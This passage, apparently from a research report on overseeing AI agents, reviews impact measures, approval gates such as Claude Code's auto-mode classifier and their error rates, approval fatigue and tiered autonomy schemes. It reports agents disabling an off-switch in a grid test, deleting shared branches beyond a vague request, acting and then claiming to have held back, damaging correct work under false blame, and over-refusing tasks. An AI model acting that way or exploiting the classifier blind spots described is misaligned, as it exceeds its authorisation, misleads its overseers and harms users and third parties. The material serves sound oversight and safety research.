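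Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a related measure called attainable utility preservation. It uses a set of extra goals and compares how well the agent could achieve each one after an action with how well it could achieve it after doing nothing:

penalty = the sum, over the extra goals i, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues penalize an action by how much it changes the best score the agent could expect on each of several goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose those scores would be 10, 8 and 6 on three goals if the agent did nothing, and 4, 8 and 9 if it pushed a box. Gains and losses both count, so the penalty is 6 + 0 + 3 = 9. The researchers divide this by the total for doing nothing, 24, to get 0.375, then multiply by a chosen weight and subtract the result from the reward.

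The measure penalises gains in ability as well as losses because an agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal. The extra goals can be random, and in the grid tests as few as five were enough to discourage side effects. This suggests that damaging the world interferes with many goals at once. However, an agent using the basic version still disabled its off-switch in one test because it compared options only one step ahead.

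### Choosing a baseline

Both measures need a baseline, and each obvious choice has produced strange behaviour or would do so:

| Baseline | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The world as it was at the start | In a sushi restaurant, the agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it and change the world |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back to break |
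| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest step | An agent driving a car pays no penalty for spilling coffee, because skipping a step would have crashed the car |

The last of these baselines avoids the first two problems, and Krakovna and colleagues got good results with it in their grids. But it can discourage an agent from tidying up. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe an agent that leaves a house to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door behind it does not reduce that penalty.

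Doing nothing is an especially poor baseline for office work, where people are often waiting for the agent to act. If the recruitment agent did nothing, nobody would get an interview. Against that baseline, inviting 12 people affects only those 12, and the measured impact on the other 388 is zero even though they lose their chance. If the baseline is a manager who reads every application, all 400 are affected. The employer has to decide what the applicants were entitled to expect before it can measure the agent's impact on them.

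Relative reachability would also be impractical to calculate for an office. Krakovna and colleagues calculated it by comparing every pair of states, and they say this exact measure is unworkable for anything more complex than a simple grid. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility idea to language-model agents by replacing the calculated values with scores from other evaluators, but the result depends on what those evaluators notice.

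### Predicting consequences and deciding whose losses count

All these methods need a prediction of what an action will do. Language models can supply one, but it may add little new information. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) found that when agents in a simulated household imagined the results of their actions, much of the benefit came from restating what they already knew. An agent that believes an overly optimistic prediction may also act when the conditions for success don't hold.

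*SoK* (2025), a survey of agent security, argues that nobody can quantify an agent's risk in advance, because software can't predict everything the agent might do. An agent with permission to read email, for example, could use it to summarise meeting notes or to steal password-reset links. This is a good argument against giving each permission a fixed risk score. It is a weaker argument against a gate that estimates the risk of a single call, because the gate can estimate risk without predicting every outcome, as insurers do when they price policies.

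Even with a perfect prediction, someone has to decide whose losses to include. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju count the losses to the person who delegated the task. Suppose a recruitment agent wrongly passes over a good applicant 5 per cent of the time. The employer has plenty of other applicants and loses perhaps £5 from each mistake, so its expected loss is 25p. If asking the employer costs £1, the agent should act alone. But the applicant may lose £2,000, and if the employer counts that, the expected loss is about £100 and the agent should ask.

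Under data-protection law, what matters is the effect on the applicant, so an employer that counts only its own costs could apply the expected-loss rule correctly and still misclassify the decision. Reversibility classes and impact measures also require a choice about which effects count. Lindner and colleagues argue that an impact measure needs a notion of which effects are bad, since otherwise it may discourage helpful changes along with harmful ones. For example, a count of reachable states treats a lost home and a misplaced box alike unless someone gives them different weights.

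### Drafts, delays and snapshots

An organisation can avoid some of these estimates by making mistakes easier to undo. An agent can save an email as a draft for someone to send, wait before making a payment, or save a copy of a file before changing it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that holding external actions until they were checked reduced irreversible mistakes.

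A delay can also change the result of the expected-loss rule. If 1 email in 100 contains a mistake that costs £200, the expected loss is £2 per email. If the agent waits 30 minutes before sending and the user catches half the mistakes in that time, the loss falls to £1, which may be less than the cost of asking the user about each email. But the delay doesn't help if the user doesn't look, and a customer who needs a refund to pay the rent may be worse off for waiting. Drafts have a similar weakness, because someone has to read and send them, and they can become another approval queue.

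Snapshots work best for things the organisation controls. *Parallax* (2026) recommends saving the existing state before any destructive action, but warns that this may not help with sent emails, published messages or other companies' services. It would require human approval for irreversible actions of that kind. *ChronoMem* (2026) notes that the "rewind" function in Google's toolkit for building agents similarly restores the session but not external systems. If a user rewinds a conversation after telling the agent to pay someone, the instruction may disappear while the payment still goes ahead.

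Restoring a full snapshot also erases everything that has happened since it was taken. *EvoUndo* (2026) tested whether software could undo one change to an agent's own setup while keeping valid later changes. Restoring the full snapshot failed in all 300 attempts for this reason. Snapshots of only the affected parts did better, but they require the software to know exactly what the change affected.

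*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back a change. It recommends linking each external action to the records that justified it, so that if a record turns out to be false, someone can find the emails and payments that relied on it and try to correct them.

The recruitment agent could use all of these methods. It could keep a copy of the original ranking, hold the twelve invitations until the manager has checked them, and leave the other 388 applications open until someone accepts the job. If she finds a mistake in the marks on Wednesday, she can correct it and invite different people. A month later, the person she hired may have left another job to take this one, and restoring the spreadsheet won't help that person or the applicant who should have been interviewed.

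## How well software and human approvers catch an agent's consequential actions

Few companies publish how often their approval checks fail. Anthropic has done so for Claude Code, its coding agent, which by default asks the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which software answers most of these requests for the user.

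### How auto mode sorts actions

In auto mode, an action goes through up to three steps:

1. **A list of safe tools.** Tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, run at once. So does anything the user has chosen to always allow, although auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any command.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder without a check, because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse a change.
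3. **A classifier.** Everything else, including system commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a second AI model that allows or blocks it.

The first two steps are a simple form of reversibility classes. They save time, but the second assumes that an earlier version of the file exists. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 40 per cent of the harmful cases where the outcome was known, someone permanently lost data. Sometimes the lost data was work that the programmer hadn't yet saved to version control, which keeps earlier versions of files. If an agent overwrites such work inside the project folder, auto mode treats the edit as routine.

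The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations. It must determine what an action would actually do and whether the user authorised it. It treats a chain of commands as a single action to avoid approving a harmful sequence one harmless step at a time, at least when the steps arrive together. It treats anything the agent chose to do by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

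More than twenty rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and skipping safeguards on shared systems. A few actions are exempt, such as installing software the project already lists. Users can edit both the rules and the exceptions.

Vague requests are the hardest to judge, because an agent's action can be related to the request without being something the user specified. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this, because the deletion couldn't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs running on a group of shared computers,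 picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually receives a reason and can look for a safer approach. A person is involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode therefore mostly replaces the human approver, whereas many other gates determine when a person must approve.

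These criteria protect users from agents that exceed their instructions, but they protect other people much less. If the recruitment agent ran under the same rules, only its twelve invitations would reach the classifier, which would probably allow them because the manager had asked for them. This is hardly a fault in auto mode, which Anthropic designed for programming. But an employer who applied its criteria to recruitment would check whether the manager had authorised each action without checking how it affected the other 388 applicants.

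### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. The second reconsiders only the actions that the first flagged, and reasons about them before deciding. Anthropic tested the stages on ordinary tool calls by its employees, on dangerous actions from real sessions, and on artificial attempts to send confidential data outside:

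| | False-positive rate, 10,000 ordinary calls | False-negative rate, 52 real dangerous actions | False-negative rate, 1,000 artificial attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17 per cent is the most important figure and also the least certain, because it represents about nine misses out of 52. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for nine out of 52 runs from about 9 to 30 per cent. The classifier might therefore miss one dangerous action in eleven, or nearly one in three. (The 6.6 per cent for the first stage is about three and a half cases, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs.)

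The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If the classifier tends to miss the same actions people miss, its actual false-negative rate is higher than the measured one.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but treated a vague remark as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. This isn't very surprising, since two programmers could easily disagree about what "clean up" covers.

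These rates are for a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with newer models. The current version may do better, but it would take a similar test to show that.

### What the rates mean for 10,000 actions

The number of mistakes also depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are dangerous:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
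|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions missed | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| Dangerous actions stopped | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Routine actions stopped | 848 | 40 |
| Share of stops that are justified | 2% | 29% |

With both stages, the confidence interval runs from about two to six misses. Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, most stopped actions are harmless, because harmless actions are so much more common. If only two of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, there would still be 40 false stops, and just 4 per cent of stops would be justified.

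Using the first stage alone would prevent about two more dangerous actions but add about 800 unnecessary stops, or nearly 400 for each dangerous action prevented. Under the expected-loss rule, this is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does at least 400 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. Deleting a company's customer database easily does that much harm, unlike deleting an old branch that nobody uses. Anthropic has chosen one setting for both. This is reasonable for a product that has to keep working, and Anthropic warns against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

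### Other gates and disagreement about the right answer

Cursor, which sells a competing coding agent, has a similar gate. Its classifier can open files before deciding, so it can check what a script contains. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews, and that about 7 per cent of conversations have at least one interruption. They give no false-negative rate, so a reader can't tell whether the classifier is accurate or too lenient.

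Cursor's developers describe a useful check for unclear rules. They run the same case through the classifier several times, and if the answer keeps changing, they conclude that the policy is probably too vague and tighten it.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found the same instability in a gate that sorts tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting something. When the model repeatedly classified ten tools chosen for their difficulty, it gave five of them inconsistent action labels. In a test of banning a whole category, the gate let through 14 per cent of the tools in that category and blocked 4 per cent of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user reduced the share let through only to 11 per cent, because the model had been confident in most of its mistakes.

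All these rates depend on someone's opinion of which actions are dangerous. *Oversight Has a Capacity* tests how much opinions vary by having three language models judge 125 coding actions that are deliberately hard to classify. The models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a strict reviewer. They agreed moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of the actions safe and the pragmatic one 87.

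A gate that always agreed with the pragmatic reviewer would therefore let through at least 42 of the 80 actions that the cautious reviewer wanted to stop. Its false-negative rate would be zero by the pragmatic reviewer's labels and over 50 per cent by the cautious reviewer's. Human reviewers might agree more than these simulated ones, and ordinary actions are easier to classify. Even so, a published error rate means little unless the company also says who labelled the test cases and what the labellers were told to look for.

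### Whether agents know when to stop

A gate would matter less if agents recognised for themselves when they shouldn't act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or contradictory records, and the agent should refuse it or ask a question. An agent passes only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

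The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of the pairs, and the average was 45.7 per cent. On average, models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at declining tasks than at completing them.

The agents were no more careful when a task would change something. They declined correctly 58.5 per cent of the time on tasks such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 61.8 per cent of the time on tasks that only called for a report. Designers who rely on an agent to ask for help with serious actions therefore can't expect it to ask more often just because the stakes are higher.

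Some failures were more harmful than others. In 17.8 per cent of the runs where an agent should have declined, it took no harmful action but didn't explain the problem. In 2.6 per cent, it acted and then claimed to have held back. Some agents noticed the problem too late. When a user asked them to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight before finding that there was no suitable seat.

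Newer models have improved, at least when there is something to notice. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, asked agents to carry out tasks like cancelling the flight reservation of a person with a given name. They varied whether two reservations matched and how much the search revealed about the second. The table gives the share of attempts in which the agent went ahead:

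| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents, average | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two records, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The earlier agents often cancelled the reservation they had open even though the search had reported a second one. The three newest models always opened the second record and then didn't act. When there was no sign of a second record, they went ahead with the cancellation almost every time.

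A more perceptive model can't fix that last problem. Zhao and colleagues prove that if a search returns the same thing whether one record matches or two, an agent that doesn't ask first will act equally often in both cases. It must either ask every time or sometimes cancel the wrong person's flight. A gate can't tell the two cases apart either, because it receives a clear instruction and what looks like the only reservation.

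Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the customer search returned the added customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. Changing the search to also check the street prevented most of the performance loss, as long as the user knew the address and gave it truthfully.

Telling agents to do only what the user's words authorise worked less well. It cut the rate at which the earlier agents acted on a counted second record from 54 to 9 per cent, but it also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one record and no reason to hesitate.

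Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. This made the agents that had held back more willing to act. But of the 12 agents that acted despite a counted second record, 11 told the user about that record in at most half of those cases. This limits the value of an undo option, because users who don't know that anything went wrong have little reason to use it.

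### A gate on irreversible actions

Software can make an agent wait even if the agent can't be trusted to stop. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in situations where someone wrongly blames an agent's finished work for a later fault. In one task, a manager blames a setting that a website needs for encrypted connections. The agent has no replacement for the setting and can't check the claim, so it should leave the setting alone and ask for evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it recognised that doing so would take the site off encrypted connections.

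Across 14 models, such accusations led agents to damage correct work in between 12.5 and 60 per cent of runs. Mao and colleagues then tried three precautions with two of the models, each running in four different agent programs:

| Precaution | Runs with damaged work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule requiring new evidence before undoing finished work | 13.2% |
| A gate that holds every irreversible action until the agent cites evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
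| The same gate, switched on only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

The gate prevented more than two thirds of the damage without having to classify each action by severity. This is good evidence that a short pause before irreversible steps helps, even when the agent has already chosen its action.

The written rule did nearly as well, which is encouraging because it takes almost no effort to add. But unlike the gate, which holds the action regardless, the rule works only if the agent follows it. The selective gate did slightly better than the general one, but it responded to the kinds of failure the benchmark measures and might not catch others.

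The experiment didn't measure how often these precautions would interfere with useful work. Every accusation was false, so an agent that refused to change anything would have scored perfectly. In an office, many complaints are justified, and a gate that delays a necessary correction does some harm.

### How often people approve what they shouldn't

Anthropic considers a false-negative rate of 17 per cent much better than running an agent without checks, but arguably worse than carefully approving each action by hand. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found that 15 of 21 commercial agent systems asked people to approve actions as they came up. It describes users as caught between approval fatigue and uncontrolled autonomy.

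Claude Code's users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this to mean that prompts offer limited protection, but the figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. If 20 actions in 10,000 are dangerous, someone who refused only those would accept 99.8 per cent. At that rate, users must be refusing some requests for other reasons, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach. Like the rate at which officials override a score, the acceptance rate depends on both how good the requests are and how well people review them.

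Yan's experiment separates the two, because Yan decided in advance which actions went beyond the task. Each of the 113 participants, none of whom had a software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the task and seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group decided whether to approve each action, a second saw only the actions an automated reviewer had flagged, and a third set their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data.

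| | Prompts per person | Excessive actions approved, of those shown |
|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18 | 40% |
| Approving what the automated reviewer flagged | 10 | 46% |
| Approving what their own rules referred to them | 10.9 | 67% |

The automated reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions and referred them to people, who let nearly half through. The reviewer's false-negative rate of zero therefore overstates how well the whole system caught such actions.

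Rules didn't help because participants mostly chose not to decide in advance. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which turned those rules back into permission prompts, and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Choosing "ask" is understandable, since few people want to ban an assistant from ever spending money.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Most participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. If that call is excluded, the rates for the first two groups fall to about 32 and 40 per cent. The trip was also imaginary, and people might guard their real bank records more closely. Even so, 11 of the 34 people asked about every action let the agent spend $25 on the lounge pass.

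Fatigue can't explain much of this result, because the whole session took about 11 minutes. Programmers do report it with longer use, however. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this.

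About three quarters of them said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But deadlines and repetition make them less careful, and one interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference. If someone clicks "allow" 50 times because they are in a hurry, the product should still ask the next time.

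### Prompts that don't show the consequences

Even an attentive person can't judge a request that leaves out what matters. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, user review contributed to 105 of the 290 problems. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like an ordinary installation, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. Because the reports cover only things that went wrong, they can't be used to estimate how often prompts work.

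Clearer wording in approval prompts would help, but probably not enough. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, with the amount, recipient or data involved, and people still approved 40 per cent of the excessive actions.

Zhong and colleagues propose letting people review results instead. Their file system holds an agent's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them, and requires approval beforehand only for sensitive access, such as reading a password file. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still held for the user to decide on. The user reviews one list of changes rather than answering many obscure questions, but a tired user can still approve a long list without reading it.

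### What experienced users do instead

People who use Claude Code a lot tend to stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions turn on full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of them. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40 per cent. Over the same period they also interrupt the agent more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next stop.)

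Anthropic interprets this as a change in how experienced users oversee the agent. They let it work, watch what it does and step in when necessary, which may be more effective than clicking through prompts.

The figures are also consistent with people paying less attention, because removing approval prompts could itself increase interruptions. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent at the next prompt, but without prompts, interrupting is the only way to stop it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17 per cent). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the data don't show how many.

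Watching an agent also works only if the person can react in time. The longest agent turns last more than 45 minutes, and a deletion takes a second. Watching is better suited to programming, where people can test the result and often reverse it, than to sending letters to job applicants.

In the same study's sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the 73 per cent figure is an upper limit. The calls were also judged one at a time, which hides any harm that builds up over a sequence. Almost half of them came from software engineering, and irreversible actions would be much more common for an agent that answers customers' emails.

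### When asking more often makes oversight worse

*Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens when a reviewer gets tired. After ℓ requests, the chance that she correctly stops a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the approver's capacity, the number of requests she can review before her attention declines. With a capacity of 25, she makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. By the 50th she catches half the dangerous actions, and from the 65th onwards she catches only a fifth.

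A gate that refers too little lets dangerous actions through itself, while one that refers too much exhausts her. In a simulation with the 125 difficult coding actions, the safest policy was always somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through | If the gate refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
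| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This is a model, not a study of people. Its result follows from the assumption that attention declines, and nobody has measured how fast attention declines in this kind of work.

Still, the formula helps to compare gates. Suppose that each version of auto mode's classifier sent everything it stopped to one reviewer with a capacity of 25, and that the 20 dangerous actions were spread evenly among 10,000:

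| | Requests | Missed by the gate | Wrongly approved by the reviewer | Total that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 57 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| First stage only | 867 | 1.3 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

The stricter gate misses fewer dangerous actions, but more than twice as many take effect. With either gate, more dangerous actions take effect than if everything flagged were blocked, because the only dangerous actions the reviewer can affect are those the gate has already stopped, and she can only release them. The benefit of having her review flagged actions is that she can approve the routine ones.

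The model doesn't include breaks, so an employer could avoid much of the problem by sharing the work among reviewers. But Yan's participants approved 40 per cent of excessive actions within their first 18 prompts, so the formula is too optimistic in implying that five reviewers with 25 requests each would catch everything. More reviewers can reduce fatigue, but they won't help if each would approve the lounge pass even when fully rested, because it seems like a good idea.

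## Whether tiered autonomy for advanced agents has the same problems

Under tiered autonomy, an organisation decides in advance how much independence an agent gets, and the agent keeps that level until someone changes it. Reviewers get fewer requests because the organisation judges the agent rather than each action.

Tiered autonomy is much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for agents that companies build for their own use, traces it to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea vehicles by remote control. Engineers and regulators use a similar scale for self-driving cars. Recent proposals for AI agents differ mainly in what determines an agent's level.

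### The person's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by what the agent's user does:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
- Level 2, collaborator: they share the planning and the work, and the user can take over any part.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads, and asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge.
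- Level 4, approver: the agent works alone and contacts the user only in specified risky situations.
- Level 5, observer: the agent works alone, and the user can only watch or stop it in an emergency.

In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy. At level 1, the user decides to read reports before looking at data, and the agent suggests search terms. At level 3, the agent draws up the plan, and the user can ask for changes but can't edit the work directly.

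Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from its capabilities. An agent that can only use a calculator has a lot of autonomy if it runs unattended all day, while a much more capable agent has little if it must consult its user before every step.

Level 4 contains a significance threshold, because someone has to specify which situations are risky. Level 5 avoids a threshold only by removing approval altogether. Even level 1 isn't entirely free of the problem, because Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent at that level can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences and that it should pause.

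The scale also describes the agent's relationship with its user, who may not be the person with the most to lose. At level 3, the recruitment agent would ask the manager which experience she values, follow her answer and still drop 388 applicants whose CVs nobody had read.

### The action's risk and reversibility

Singapore's government launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. The digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presents it as guidance for organisations that deploy agents. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), organisations should assess an agent's risk using factors such as how much error the field can tolerate, whether the agent can access sensitive data, how far its actions reach and whether anyone can reverse them. They should also keep the assessment up to date and set checkpoints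 where a person must approve the agent's next action.

The framework lists four occasions for such approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour by the agent, and boundaries that the user has set. "High-stakes" is about as vague as "significant". Irreversibility is easier to judge, but sending an email is irreversible whether the email is harmless or disastrous.

Unusual behaviour is a more interesting trigger, because software can detect it without estimating how much harm an action would do. If an agent that normally pays ten invoices a day tries to pay 300, a person should look, whatever the amounts. But this trigger misses harm that an agent causes in its normal work, such as any harm the recruitment agent does when it ranks 400 people and invites twelve, which is its usual task.

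User-defined boundaries leave users to draw the line between routine and consequential tasks themselves. In Yan's experiment, people who could set their own rules mostly chose to be asked each time instead.

### What the organisation permits

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil. It has five levels of permission:

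| Level | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Carry out one limited task when someone calls it | Start each task and correct its mistakes |
| A2 | Recommend | Make the decisions and carry them out |
| A3 | Carry out a workflow | Supervise, and approve actions unless these are reversible or have other safeguards |
| A4 | Pursue a goal, sometimes through irreversible actions | Set the goal and limits, and handle exceptions |
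| A5 | Run an operation within a policy | Set the policy |

Reviewers first rate what the agent can technically do, from C1 to C5. This rating caps its permission level, so a C3 agent can get A3 at most. Reviewers then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, and if it isn't, they try the next level down. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

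ExxonMobil has applied this to two systems. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors and starts jobs to fill them. It is capable enough for A4, but the company holds it at A3 because a badly chosen job could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. It could work at A3, but the company only lets it give advice because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is installed in a well.

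The procedure stops a company from granting an agent more independence just because a new model can handle it. It still depends on judging whether a risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil does with its existing risk questionnaire. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how much reviewers' judgements vary, so there is no evidence yet that two reviewers would choose the same level.

Zheng and colleagues justify A3 for the sensor system partly by describing its repairs as reversible, but they also warn that a repair could lower data quality without anyone noticing. Both can be true, because an engineer can reverse a bad repair only after discovering it. A cautious reviewer might give more weight to that delay and choose A2, which Zheng and colleagues also consider workable.

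The advisory system has a different weakness. The company relies on engineers to catch bad recommendations, but they have no independent source of correct answers to check against. This lack is a good reason to keep the system from acting alone, but it also makes the engineers' review harder. An employer that restricts its recruitment agent to advice gets even less protection, because a ranking is already advice, and a busy manager may follow it without question.

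### Limits on authority

Software can enforce some limits without anyone reviewing the agent's actions. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) combines such limits with levels of autonomy for an agent that trades shares. At A0 the agent may only observe, at A1 it may recommend, and at A2 it may act once a person approves. At A3 it may act alone within its limits, and at A4 it may also pass some of its authority to other agents.

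The level doesn't determine what the agent may trade or how much. In a sample set of limits, the agent may trade shares in only three companies. It needs approval for orders above $20,000 and can't place any above $30,000. It may hold no more than 25 per cent of the portfolio in one company, may lose no more than 3 per cent in a day, and may not withdraw cash. The software denies any consequential action that nobody has expressly permitted.

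Suppose the portfolio is worth $100,000. The agent can buy $20,000 of Nvidia shares without asking, but a second order of that size would take Nvidia to 40 per cent of the portfolio, so the software blocks it. Since the agent can choose from only three companies, it can't buy shares that would take its total holding above $75,000, however confident it is.

Nobody has to decide whether any of these trades is significant. The limit on holdings also covers repeated orders that would each fall under a per-order limit, as the £480 refunds each fell under the online shop's £500 limit. Someone still has to choose the 25 per cent, but only once and with time to consider it.

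Such limits contain only the harm that comes from the actions they restrict. A recruitment agent with no budget and no email account can still rank 400 applicants. The manager can then send the invitations herself from its list, so the limits don't protect the applicants at the bottom.

Shajari also deals with approvals that go out of date. The security organisation OWASP describes a purchasing agent that gets approval for a series of purchases and keeps buying under it after the user has lowered the spending limit. In Shajari's design, each approval carries a version number, which changes whenever the agent's authority does. If a market shock reduces the agent's trading limit while an order that the software approved under version 41 is still in a queue, the number moves to 42. The software then rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again.

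In Shajari's tests, the software rejected outdated orders before they reached a simulated broker. This is useful evidence for the mechanism, but the tests covered only trading, and Shajari supplied the changes. The software can't respond to a change that nobody has reported. For example, if a council's funding panel starts reading summaries that managers approved for handovers, the version number stays the same.

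### The type of task

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by the kind of checking they need. Software can verify some outputs, such as a mathematical proof. People can audit others by sampling, as with content moderation. Long, open-ended jobs need checkpoints. Setting a goal, such as a research agenda, stays with whoever has the authority to do so. Some decisions, such as a medical sign-off, need a person who will answer for them.

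A task can belong to several of these tiers at once. Software can check that a coding agent's program compiles, a tester can sample how it behaves, and a manager may have to approve its release. Using several tiers is more realistic than giving the agent a single label, and one check may catch what another misses. An organisation assigns the tiers by grading the task high, medium or low on four scales, including how easily anyone can verify its output. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these grades are qualitative judgements.

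For long jobs, they calculate how much work an agent may do between checks:

L* = the largest whole number no greater than ln τ / ln p

Here p is the chance that the agent gets a unit of work right if all earlier work was right, and τ is the lowest acceptable chance that all the work since the last check is right. If p is 0.95 and τ is 0.5, someone should check the work after every 13 units.

The answer depends on what counts as a unit. Li and colleagues suggest one full cycle in which a coding agent edits a program, tests it and tries again. A developer who counts single commands instead has to measure p again, because reusing the 95 per cent figure would put a check after every 13 commands. Measuring p also requires a definition of "right" that accounts for irreversible consequences, so a person still has to decide which consequences matter.

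The result depends heavily on the reviewer. A job of 100 units needs eight checks at this spacing. If each check corrects 99 per cent of faulty work, the chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is at most about 4 per cent. If each check corrects only 60 per cent, that upper limit rises to about 82 per cent. When Yan asked people about every action, they stopped roughly 60 per cent of the excessive ones.

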